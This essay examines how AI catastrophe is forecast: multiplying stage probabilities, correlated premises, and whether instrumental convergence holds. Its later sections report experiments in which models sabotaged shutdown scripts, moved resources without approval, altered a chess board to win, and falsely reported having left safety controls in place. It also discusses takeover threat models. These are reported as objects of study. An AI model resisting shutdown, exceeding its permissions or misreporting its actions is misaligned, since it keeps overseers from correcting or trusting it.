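Yudkowsky's worst example was a calculation by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics would work by listing about thirty things that could go wrong. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were already conditional. For example, he had estimated the chance of the cryonics organisation going out of business on the assumption that society had not collapsed first. He had left out other routes to revival because he thought only one mattered, scanning the brain and simulating it. He gave physical revival less than a 0.1 percent chance because the preserving chemicals are so toxic. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided, before building the model, what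 probability would make him sign up.

Kaufman accepted part of the criticism. His first version had several categories for "other" problems, which together gave cryonics a 75 percent chance of failing for reasons he hadn't named, and he later corrected this. He also agreed that people struggle to imagine fully what they would believe after several surprises. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained the difficulty using Kaufman's figures, which gave about a 3 percent chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become popular and successful, and that would make most of the later failures less likely too. Kaufman would have had to rethink each of his thirty probabilities in light of all the earlier ones.

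He still thought the method usually worked well. Businesses use it to estimate how many potential customers will end up buying, and they do much better than by guessing the overall rate. Another commenter remembered the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project using it all the time. But a business can measure the conditional probabilities by counting how many of the customers who completed one step went on to the next. Nobody can do this for the steps to an AI catastrophe, so forecasters have to imagine those probabilities.

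### A valid rule with bad inputs

Multiplying the stages is not itself a mistake. For any four events:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

The rule holds whether or not the events are independent. A LessWrong commenter joked that people who deny it commit the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". Another described a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is 1/3, not (1/3)^100, because after one blue bean the rest are certain to be blue.

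Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives only the chance of reaching the outcome through all of those steps. The engineer in the dam example found a 0.5 percent chance that heavy rain and a jammed gate would make the dam fail. If an earthquake could also destroy it, the engineer has to add that risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the same correction to AI by including in the total risk existential outcomes that happen without the specified catastrophe, such as a gradual but permanent loss of human power. A forecaster who leaves these out is assuming that their probability is zero.

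The LessWrong user AronT, in *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), argues that people worry too much about missing routes and too little about how strongly the stages are correlated. One general belief can affect several estimates. For example, someone who thinks society copes badly with powerful incentives will probably assign high probabilities both to developers wanting to build dangerous systems and to their deploying them unsafely. The stages also usually come from someone else's worldview, and each one that comes true is evidence for that whole worldview. AronT compares this to a trader who loses money betting on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer on successive days, and who should then hesitate before betting against the market on Boeing, even if the reasons for each bet were unrelated.

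These problems make it hard to judge very low totals. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied conditional probabilities ranging from 16 to 95 percent and got 0.4 percent for AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They thought careful use of the method gives lower answers than people expect. A critic replied that anyone who multiplies six or more stages to get a tiny number has at least a 90 percent chance of having severely underestimated it. The critic gave the forecaster a 90 percent chance of not underestimating the first stage, then 80, 70, 60, 55 and 50 percent for the others, and multiplied these to get 8 percent. But this argument also multiplies six middling probabilities, and it ignores the possibility that an overestimate at one stage offsets an underestimate at another.

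A forecaster can condition on the earlier stages and still count the same evidence twice. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gave a 2.6 percent chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone:

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% |
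| Better alignment methods fail too | 30% |
| No near miss leads people to shut them down | 40% |
| The AI is able to defeat humanity | 80% |

Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the fallacy, because he had explicitly assumed that the earlier safeguards failed. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, MIRI researcher Max Harms objects that he did not apply this assumption thoroughly. Harms points out that one of the Bulldog's reasons for trusting better methods is that developers can shape an AI's drives by rewarding good behaviour, but that step should already assume that ordinary training of this kind has failed. Harms suggests merging the two alignment steps into one with a 91 percent chance of success, which leaves the total unchanged but makes it easier to see how optimistic the estimate is.

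If the failure of ordinary training showed that alignment was hard, the chance that better methods would work might fall from 70 to 40 percent, which would double the total to 5.2 percent. Harms also lists other routes to catastrophe. One is people misusing an AI that does what they want. Bentham's Bulldog had separately put the chance of this at 8 percent, about three times his figure for misalignment.

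### Soares's case that ruin is disjunctive

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, addressed people who thought he saw ruin as a narrow target that humanity would somehow manage to hit. He believes that most possible futures end in ruin and that survival is the narrow target. His figure of over 90 percent is for ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes. He sorts what has to go right into three groups:

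- **The state of the world.** There has to be a way of using early AGI to stop others from destroying the world, and a leading developer has to know of it and accept it. That developer needs enough time to build and align its system, which probably means that it is several years ahead or that all its rivals are cautious and friendly. Governments must not get in the way.
- **Technical alignment.** Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and they have to do much of the work without an AGI to study. Their work also has to be central to how developers build AGI.
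- **Conduct inside the organisation.** The team has to care about alignment in the right way, tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and notice warning signs. It also has to avoid leaks and splits that would spread the technology.

Soares calls this a very rough model. He notes that a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination, and that humanity might avoid the problem altogether, for example by learning to run detailed copies of human brains on computers before anyone builds AGI.

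A commenter called titotal objected that Soares had left out a premise, that an early rogue AI would be almost certain to defeat humanity. If it had only an even chance of winning, humanity could fail to meet the requirements and still survive half the time. Bensinger defended the premise by arguing that evolution never selected human brains for science, so machines could far surpass them. He cited AlphaGo Zero, which played itself for about 72 hours and surpassed what people had learned about Go in 2,500 years. This is some evidence for the premise, though defeating humanity is very different from mastering Go. Soares's list doesn't support a figure above 90 percent without the premise.

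Another critic thought that some of the requirements were already met or nearly certain. In the critic's view, alignment researchers already play a central part in AGI development, and a usable strategy is over 95 percent likely to exist if everything else goes well. Adding requirements like these to the list hardly reduces the chance of survival.

### Correlation through competence

Soares expected critics to accuse him of committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, by multiplying several fairly low chances of success as if they were independent. He agrees that the successes are correlated, because they all depend on how competently humanity deals with AI. Solving one problem would be evidence that people can solve the others, so he accepts that listing more problems can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

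Suppose survival has three requirements, each with a 30 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance of meeting all three is 2.7 percent. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that humanity will prove competent, and that each requirement has a 90 percent chance if it does and a 15 percent chance if it doesn't. Each requirement still has a 30 percent chance overall, but the chance of meeting all three is about 15 percent:

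0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.15³ ≈ 0.149

The multiplication rule gives the same answer if each probability accounts for the earlier successes. Meeting the first requirement raises the chance that humanity is competent from 20 to 60 percent, which raises the chance of meeting the next requirement from 30 to 60 percent. After two successes, the chance of a third is 82.5 percent, and 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.825 is again about 0.149. A forecaster who uses 30 percent for every step ignores the evidence of competence from earlier successes.

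Soares's limit is exact only if competent people would be certain to meet every requirement. The last column of this table assumes this, and lowers the chance of meeting each requirement without competence to 12.5 percent so that each one's overall chance stays at 30 percent.

| Requirements | Chance of meeting all, if independent | If competence makes each 90% likely | If competence makes each certain |
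|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 14.9% | 20.2% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 10.6% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 7.0% | 20.0% |

If competent people can still fail, a longer list of requirements reduces the chance of survival, but far more slowly than if the requirements were independent. The chance that people are competent matters more than the length of the list. With three requirements, doubling that chance from 20 to 40 percent raises the chance of survival from 15 to 29 percent, if nothing else changes.

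People who dispute Soares's figure should therefore look for evidence about competence. He cites the early response to COVID-19, when the US government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. Carlsmith thinks the reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island, is also informative. The record of AI developers may be more relevant than either. One LessWrong commenter suggested checking whether they prevent problems or only fix them afterwards. A team that only fixes problems afterwards gives us less reason to expect it to prevent one that must not happen even once.

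### The same mistakes in reverse

People who avoid extreme probabilities will overestimate disjunctions, just as they underestimate conjunctions. Suppose there are ten independent paths to a disaster, each with a 1 percent chance, but a forecaster is reluctant to go below 5 percent for any of them. The true risk is about 10 percent, but the forecaster's estimate comes to about 40 percent. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum calls this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy and notes that people rarely do this arithmetic. They usually just call the case for an outcome disjunctive, so nobody sees the inflated figures.

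The total risk from several paths also depends on how they are correlated. Ten paths that each have a 5 percent chance carry a total risk of 50 percent if no two can happen together, 40 percent if they are independent, and only 5 percent if they all happen in exactly the same circumstances. Adding the chances is correct only in the first case.

A dialogue on LessWrong uses Yudkowsky's objection, the multiple-stage fallacy, against arguments that survival is unlikely. The pessimist, Doomimir, says that two dozen things may change when AI systems become too powerful for people to correct, and that humans can't get all of them right on the first attempt. The optimist, Simplicia, asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose the right probability for some claim is 0.9, and someone splits the claim into 24 steps. If they give each step 0.95, which seems generous, and treat the steps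 as independent, they get about 0.29. To get 0.9, they would have to give each step about 0.996, which sounds far too confident.

Simplicia draws a comparison with programs that generate pictures. These programs exist, although a sceptic could have said that they must learn about hands, birds, composition and colour separately, and would surely fail at one of them. That objection is wrong because the problems aren't independent. A commenter pointed out that developers did not get image generation right on the first attempt. Early programs made terrible pictures, which did no harm, and people improved the programs step by step. The comparison therefore shows that one method can solve many problems together, but not that it will do so when the first failure is fatal. Doomimir only calls the question stupid, so it goes unanswered in the dialogue.

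Survival over time can be split up just as easily. Harms imagines someone who divides the next hundred years into single years and feels that a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligent AI is sensible for each year. That implies a 63 percent chance of doom over the century. At 99.9 percent a year, the chance of doom would be under 10 percent, and nobody has an intuition about the year 2093 precise enough to choose between 99 and 99.9 percent.

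Another LessWrong writer combines the two forms to account for risk over time, treating the risk from any one AGI project as conjunctive and the risk from all successive projects as disjunctive. In the model, the first AGI causes doom only if it has an incentive to take over, developers fail to align it, it gets access to the outside world, and it is powerful enough to succeed. The writer estimates these at 35, 25, 75 and 80 percent, each assuming the earlier conditions hold, for a total of about 5 percent. If each of twenty projects independently carried the same risk, the total would be 66 percent. The writer settles on about 25 percent, because the projects' outcomes would be closely related and alignment and monitoring should improve with practice. That adjustment is a judgement, and it affects the answer more than whether the argument is called conjunctive or disjunctive.

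### Checking one list against the other

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares objects that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with a probability of catastrophe near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three, and Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent lies between them. Carlsmith had also restated his argument in terms of survival, but this didn't answer the objection, because only one step has to fail for humanity to survive. Even odds on each of six steps therefore make survival 98 percent likely.

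Soares found the effect in his own numbers. He gave catastrophe a 77 percent chance using a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument but 69 percent using all six steps, even though he was on guard against the problem. The superforecasters' estimates for Carlsmith's premises had a similar discrepancy. Forecasters can check for such inconsistencies by merging some steps, estimating again and comparing the totals.

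Carlsmith replied that some claims are conjunctive. The chance of being hit by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery, is low under any phrasing. The skill is in dividing a claim where it naturally divides and, if one factor links several steps, making that factor its own step. Silver could have asked how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner, then estimated his chances with and without that advantage. The same method works for the competence example. Carlsmith also thought that at least three of his own claims were clearly separate: that advanced AI will arrive by 2070, that aligning it is difficult, and that people will fail and die as a result.

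Soares's remedy was to describe both catastrophe and survival as lists of conditions that must all hold, then compare them. For example, he supposed that survival needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Chances of 50, 75 and 60 percent give a 22.5 percent chance of survival. If Carlsmith's list gives catastrophe 5 percent, the remaining 72.5 percent covers futures in which at least one condition on each list fails. Alignment might be hard and time short, for instance, but people might still shut a dangerous system down before it takes over. Carlsmith replied that humanity would have some chance of surviving without all three of Soares's conditions, so the argument depends mainly on whether they are necessary.

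Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates for the six premises show how much they disagree about this. Carlsmith originally gave a 40 percent chance that alignment would prove difficult, and Soares gave 90 percent. If alignment does prove difficult, and people can build such systems and have strong incentives to do so, Carlsmith's remaining estimates imply a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and Soares's imply 90 percent. Soares was much less hopeful that people would contain the damage. He thought an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage could probably kill everyone, so he expected few warnings and little chance to recover.

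## Which arguments for AI catastrophe share premises

Soares's requirements for survival were correlated because all of them depended on how competent people are. Arguments for catastrophe can be linked in a similar way. If several depend on the same claim about AI or people, and that claim is false, they all fail. The list of ten arguments that Katja Grace and Nathan Young made for AI Impacts in 2024 is useful for checking which arguments share premises, because it gives the premises of each one.

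### The ten arguments

In a sentence each, they are:

1. Competent non-aligned agents: people will build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals, will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and will lose control of the future to them.
2. Second species: humans dominate other animals through superior cognitive and coordination abilities, so AI with abilities superior to ours will dominate humans.
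3. Loss of control via inferiority: AI will become so much better at making decisions that people will hand most decisions over to it, and with them control of the future.
4. Loss of control via speed: AI will make events move too fast for people to steer them.
5. Human non-alignment: AI may give some people enough power to create a future that most others would consider catastrophic.
6. Catastrophic tools: AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them.
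7. Powerful black boxes: nobody understands the mechanisms inside modern AI systems, which makes undesired effects more likely, and in a powerful system those effects could be catastrophic.
8. Multi-agent dynamics: AI will intensify competition, which can produce results that none of the competitors wants.
9. Large impacts: AI will change the world a great deal, and large changes generally raise the chance of large risks.
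10. Expert opinion: the people best placed to judge often give a substantial probability to extinction or similar disempowerment.

Grace and Young warn that the ten arguments often lack independent evidence or independent scenarios. A related AI Impacts page, *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?*, helps to explain this warning because it groups most of the arguments by scenario. It lists the arguments about competent agents, a second species and the two kinds of lost control as reasons to expect the same outcome, in which malign AI agents control the future. It counts the arguments from large impacts and expert opinion as general evidence that doesn't point to a particular scenario.

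Arguments for the same scenario can have different premises. For example, the argument from competent non-aligned agents requires AI to take control from people, while in the argument from inferiority people hand it over. Someone who doubts that AI will seek power has an objection to the first argument but not the second.

### Which premises each argument needs

The table shows which of five premises are needed or helpful for each of the ten arguments. A premise is needed if the argument would fail or lose most of its force without it, and helpful if it supports a step that something else could also support. The marks are an interpretation of the premises AI Impacts states, not its own classification, and readers could reasonably disagree with some of them.

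| Argument | AI systems will pursue goals | Instrumental convergence | Those goals will conflict with human welfare | AI will be capable enough to prevail | People will fail to correct course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Second species | Needed | Helpful | Helpful | Needed | Needed |
| Loss of control via inferiority | Helpful | Not needed | Helpful | Needed | Needed |
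| Loss of control via speed | Helpful | Not needed | Helpful | Needed | Needed |
| Human non-alignment | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Catastrophic tools | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Powerful black boxes | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Needed | Needed |
| Multi-agent dynamics | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Helpful | Needed |
| Large impacts | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Helpful | Helpful |
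| Expert opinion | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |

Here AI "prevails" if it defeats people, if it displaces or outpaces them, or if it enables some people to overcome the rest.

The argument about competent non-aligned agents relies most heavily on instrumental convergence, although its summary doesn't use the term. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system that only wants to prove theorems. It would have no reason to conflict with humanity unless it also wanted things that help it prove theorems, such as money to spend on research assistants or computing equipment. They add that people might deliberately give an AI power-seeking goals, in which case instrumental convergence wouldn't be needed to explain why it sought power. AI Impacts, which sets out the argument in *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, judges it suggestive but not watertight.

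The arguments from catastrophic tools and human non-alignment don't depend on the thesis. A terrorist could use AI to design a pathogen even if the AI had no goals of its own, and a dictator could use it to crush opponents. But a dictatorship run by people would not be an AI catastrophe in the sense used here, because humans would still control the future. Human non-alignment is an argument for AI catastrophe only if the people whom AI empowers cause extinction or permanently give up human control.

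The second species argument is harder to classify. It relies on a precedent rather than a theory, so it could be right even if nobody knew why more capable species dominate. However, the likely explanation is probably that these species want land, food and safety for their own purposes, which is instrumental convergence again. The argument from black boxes is also incomplete. A system that nobody understands may well do something undesired, but AI Impacts points out that the harm need not be large enough to threaten humanity. Instrumental convergence is one reason to expect that it would be.

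Expert opinion partly repeats the other nine arguments, because experts can't observe the probability of catastrophe and have to estimate it from arguments. Their estimates are therefore not wholly independent evidence. They still add something if experts know facts that the list leaves out, or have found that the arguments stand up to criticism. The estimates also may not depend much on instrumental convergence. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. Some of the others may know the idea without the name, but most experts probably weren't persuaded mainly by an argument whose central term they didn't recognise.

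### What remains without instrumental convergence

Six of the ten arguments do not need instrumental convergence, even as support, but all six draw on claims about AI's capabilities and how people respond. Nearly all ten arguments would be weaker if AI progress stopped for good at a modest level, or if governments and companies dealt well with each danger as it arose.

The arguments are less closely tied than these two columns suggest, because the same words stand for different claims in different arguments. Bales and colleagues describe three ways AI systems could gain power: by being far more capable than any human, by being very numerous, or by receiving power from people who find them useful. The argument from inferiority requires only the last. The catastrophic tools argument requires AI that is good at biology or weapons design, which might arrive long before AI that could overcome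 organised resistance.

The arguments also depend on different human failures. The argument from competent non-aligned agents requires researchers to fail at alignment, while the argument from catastrophic tools requires governments to fail to control dangerous materials or prepare defences. A country might avoid one failure and not the other, but general incompetence would make both more likely.

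Some counterarguments also apply to several arguments at once. AI Impacts notes that companies are more competent than individual people, yet people generally avoid being overpowered by them. If this is because companies have to compete for customers and keep their trust, people might control AI systems in the same way. This would weaken the argument from inferiority most directly, but it would also make competent non-aligned agents less threatening.

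### How strong instrumental convergence has to be

The weak form of instrumental convergence is hard to deny, since money and survival help with many goals. Bensinger's argument in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* needs a stronger form, which he calls catastrophic instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals would favour killing everyone given the chance. He reasons that humans are potential threats to an AI and use resources that it could put to other ends.

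Thorstad, in his June 2026 paper, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Getting from the first claim to the third requires showing that AI systems will lack such competing concerns or give them too little weight.

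Defenders of arguments for AI catastrophe usually rely on the claim that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The well-known examples of training gone wrong, such as an agent that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests, involve very simple systems and slight damage. Stuart Russell imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

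This reply shows that modern AI need not interpret instructions as crudely as Russell's imaginary system does. It is weaker evidence of how a model would act when it has real tools and is struggling to finish a task, because a model can describe good behaviour without behaving that way.

### Attempts to prove it

Other writers have tried to prove mathematically that power is useful for most goals. Thorstad concentrates on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and conclude that agents usually do better by keeping their options open. In a simplified version, an agent can shut itself down or enter one of three rooms, and must stay wherever it goes. If we know nothing about its values, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a 75 percent chance that it will avoid shutdown. With 99 rooms, the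 chance is 99 percent.

Thorstad objects that the designers could replace the single shutdown state with a large "Dreamland" of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can never return. With three rooms and 97 dream states, the agent would have a 97 percent chance of preferring a dream. If the theorem predicts real behaviour, the danger seems easy to fix, but if a sensible agent would treat all the dreams as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to what it will do.

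He also denies that an agent with good values is just lucky not to have others. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but given how he learned his values, he could not easily have ended up that way. Training may likewise make some values much more likely than others in an AI. This is a good objection to treating an AI's goals as a random draw, though it leaves open how reliable the training will be.

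Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the thesis. He models an agent's situation as a finite tree of choices and chance events, and assumes the agent maximises expected utility. Because we don't know the agent's final goals, he draws its utilities at random, without favouring any outcome. He concludes that power is a convergent goal in this setting, but that this result may not predict much, because we often can't tell which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a fortune and a seat in government each make possible some things the other does not.

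The problem shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power, since an agent that can bring about almost anything is well placed to achieve almost any goal. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining such power. People worried about catastrophe care most about this case, which is also the hardest to test with experiments on today's systems. Tarsney leaves open how much weight the whole argument deserves, partly because he thinks it is unclear whether the tendency will be hard for developers to train away.

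In their 2024 review, Bales and colleagues add that the argument for one subgoal can fail while the arguments for others hold. One critic they discuss, Salib, argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its successor's goals. Another, Gallow, finds that only some of the proposed subgoals are convergent. Refuting the argument for self-improvement would not refute the argument for avoiding shutdown. Instrumental convergence is therefore partly a set of separate premises, even though it looks like a single shared one.

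### The exchange in *Philosophy of AI*

In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examined four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban AI research. If extremely powerful AI arrived, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. They gave instrumental convergence as one reason to doubt that AI's goals would keep humanity safe.

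Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, replied that they had not shown why powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Svarc grants that AI systems may seek some power, just as a father needs some resources to care for his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always in the father's interest, however much he already has. Svarc argues that showing AI would destroy humanity requires a stronger premise, called Instrumental Power Risk: for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power would be the AI's best way to get what it wants overall, even if doing so destroyed humanity.

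In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues largely accept the point but deny that it refutes them, because they never meant to prove that alignment will fail. They consider separately whether AI will seek power and self-preservation, whether people will treat it very badly, and whether catastrophe will follow if both happen. An AI that people constantly replace and exploit would have more reason to fight them. If the three probabilities were 50, 20 and 30 percent, which are made-up numbers, the risk of catastrophe by this route would be 3 percent. They say their argument only needs to lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points.

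How probable the catastrophic version of instrumental convergence has to be depends on the kind of argument it is used in. A chain of premises can end in near-certain ruin only if that version is very probable. As one weak argument among several, it needs only a modest chance of being true, but it then gives only modest support.

### Experiments on shutdown and shortcuts

AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* points out that the classic arguments predate large language models and do not always fit how these models behave. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether the models resist shutdown or break rules to complete a task. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one such test, in which AI agents playing chess against a very strong program sometimes altered the board in their favour, especially after being told that they could not win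 by playing normally.

The most disputed experiment comes from the group Palisade Research. A model worked through a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut it down. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, and sometimes did so even after instructions to allow the shutdown. For Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a team built a similar test in 2025 and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through each version 1,000 times. The team counted the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem:

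| Version of the test | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same instruction, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The failures in the first two rows include harmless acts, such as trying to submit answers early, as well as attempts to disable the shutdown script. With the clearest instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied in all 500 of their runs. Palisade had still found some resistance with clearer instructions, but Google DeepMind found that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions, not a drive to survive, explained the behaviour, though it did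 not rule out a mild preference for survival. Gemini's reasoning also often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle, so its behaviour may reveal little about how it would respond to a real threat.

A commenter objected that the team had tested for the wrong thing. Instrumental convergence concerns survival as a means to other ends, and the model seems to have resisted shutdown because it would have kept the model from finishing its task. The commenter argued that the model's response to clear instructions only showed that it put obeying them ahead of finishing the task, and that developers can't write such an instruction for every dangerous means to an end.

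One of the investigators replied that a model may avoid shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task, or because training gave it a general tendency to preserve itself. The investigator thought the results fitted the first explanation and gave no evidence of the second. The commenter saw no sharp difference between the two, and expected smarter systems to notice that the same reasoning applies to more and more tasks.

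The last row of the table fits either view. A system that cares only about the task has no reason to avoid shutdown once it has submitted its answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a strong desire to survive for its own sake, but weak evidence against instrumental convergence. It is still unsettled whether future systems will have longer-term goals that shutdown would always interrupt.

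*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), a larger study, tested whether usefulness affects this kind of behaviour. It gave ten models seven realistic office tasks on a computer. In one, a team's cloud budget was running out. The model was supposed to scale down services and request an extension, but it could also take credits from another team without the required approval. Each task had eight versions, and each model tried every version three times, making 1,680 runs in total.

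Models took such shortcuts in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Comparing pairs of versions showed what made shortcuts more or less common:

| Change to the task | Change in shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The approved route no longer works | +15.7 |
| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The rules about the shortcut become vague | +4.8 |
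| The instructions call success critical | 0.0 |
| Existential language is added to the critical stakes | −0.5 |
| A permitted shortcut becomes useless for the task | −7.6 |

The last row is the best evidence for a weak form of instrumental convergence, because the models mostly stopped taking a permitted shortcut when it no longer helped. The first row needs more caution, because a model could not finish the task honestly with the approved route blocked, though it could still report that it was stuck. GPT-5.5 did so in the budget task, while GLM-5.1, another of the ten models, moved 500 credits on the assumption that the finance department would sort it out later. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy cut the number of shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4.

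Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues count some ordinary rule-breaking along with self-preservation and acquiring resources, and did not test whether models with very different final goals converge on the same means. They found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests, but they did find some false reports. For example, Gemini Pro changed the controls that would have shut down a training run, then reported that it had avoided bypassing them. This is a reason to give little weight to GPT-4o's answers to Thorstad about what it would do.

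Rates in other experiments vary with the design. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe one benchmark in which models often chose dangerous tools under pressure. They also describe a study in more realistic settings, where scheming was rare but very sensitive to prompts that encouraged the model to act on its own initiative. Neither result gives a usable estimate of how often deployed systems will seek power.

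Even when a model resists shutdown, instrumental reasoning may not be the cause. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying patterns from human writing, in which people protect those they care about, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. If so, AI systems could resist human control even if instrumental convergence were false.

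### Misuse and gradual collapse

The experiments and the philosophical debate support the weak form of instrumental convergence much better than the catastrophic form. For someone who accepts only the weak form, paths to catastrophe that don't depend on instrumental convergence become more important. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) describes five families of bad outcomes, only one of which is a loss of control to misaligned AI. The others are catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power among a few people, a global shift towards authoritarian states, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller problems combine. Not all of these outcomes would be AI catastrophes, since Barak includes some that are very bad for the United States alone.

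Barak thinks current models show "bounded misalignment". They may cheat at a task or break rules to finish it, but they do not secretly pursue some unrelated long-term goal. The shortcuts that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found fit this description, since nearly all were attempts to complete the assigned task. If misalignment stays bounded, people can use some AI systems to monitor others without expecting them to conspire. But once AI systems help build their successors, Barak expects misalignment either to shrink or to grow with each generation, and he is optimistic but not certain that developers can make it shrink.

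The risk from misuse depends mainly on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Barak expects it to help defenders more in cybersecurity, because it makes software cheap to fix and can give even a small hospital round-the-clock protection. He is less sure about biological weapons. Neither judgement depends on whether AI has goals.

Barak thinks that if things go badly, the hot mess is the most likely form. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and terrorists then use AI in an attack. The US government restricts the best models to security work and AI research, China starts a secret programme, and one side strikes first because it believes it has a temporary lead. No AI seeks power, though Barak includes incidents in which misaligned systems act without permission. The story combines the arguments from catastrophic tools, multi-agent dynamics and large impacts. It would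 end in an AI catastrophe only if the war led to extinction or to a permanent loss of human control.

In the *Philosophy of AI* exchange, Kate Vredenburgh drew a related distinction between decisive risks, which strike all at once, and accumulative risks, which build slowly. A nuclear holocaust is decisive, while a financial crisis can follow years of growing fragility in the financial system. Loss of control via inferiority fits the accumulative pattern, since people could hand over one sensible decision at a time without stopping ever seeming urgent. Cappelen and colleagues reply that accumulative risks can include extinction, since AI systems might gather power slowly before destroying humanity all at once. If those systems gathered power in order to use it, a gradual account would still depend on instrumental convergence.

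Only some versions of gradual collapse and misuse therefore avoid the premise of instrumental convergence, but every version requires people to fail to correct course. Failures to prevent both would usually be signs of the same incompetence, but a remedy for one path to catastrophe may make another more likely. Barak notes that restricting powerful models to governments and a few trusted companies would make misuse harder but could concentrate power, while giving everyone access would do the reverse.

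## How much shared premises weaken a set of arguments

Sinick described how a list of weak arguments can fail when one overlooked fact undermines all of them. An investor has four reasons to back a startup: the sector is growing, colleagues think it's a good place to invest, the business plan looks sound, and the people are impressive. But the sector is growing because it's in a bubble, and the colleagues like it because they haven't noticed the bubble either. The investor judges the plan by ideas that the bubble has made popular. Talented people are joining because everyone is, so their presence doesn't show that they chose well. The example is hypothetical, and Sinick didn't know whether it happens in practice, but he suspected that this kind of shared error is usually why skilled people go wrong with many weak arguments.

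Even a small chance of a bubble does a lot of damage. Suppose that in normal times each reason has an 80 percent chance of applying to a startup that will succeed and a 20 percent chance of applying to one that will fail, independently of the other reasons. In a bubble, all four apply to every startup. The investor starts with even odds of success and checks the reasons one by one, finding that each applies:

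| Reasons found to apply | Chance of success if a bubble is impossible | Chance of success if a bubble has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 83% |
| 3 | 98% | 84% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 82% |

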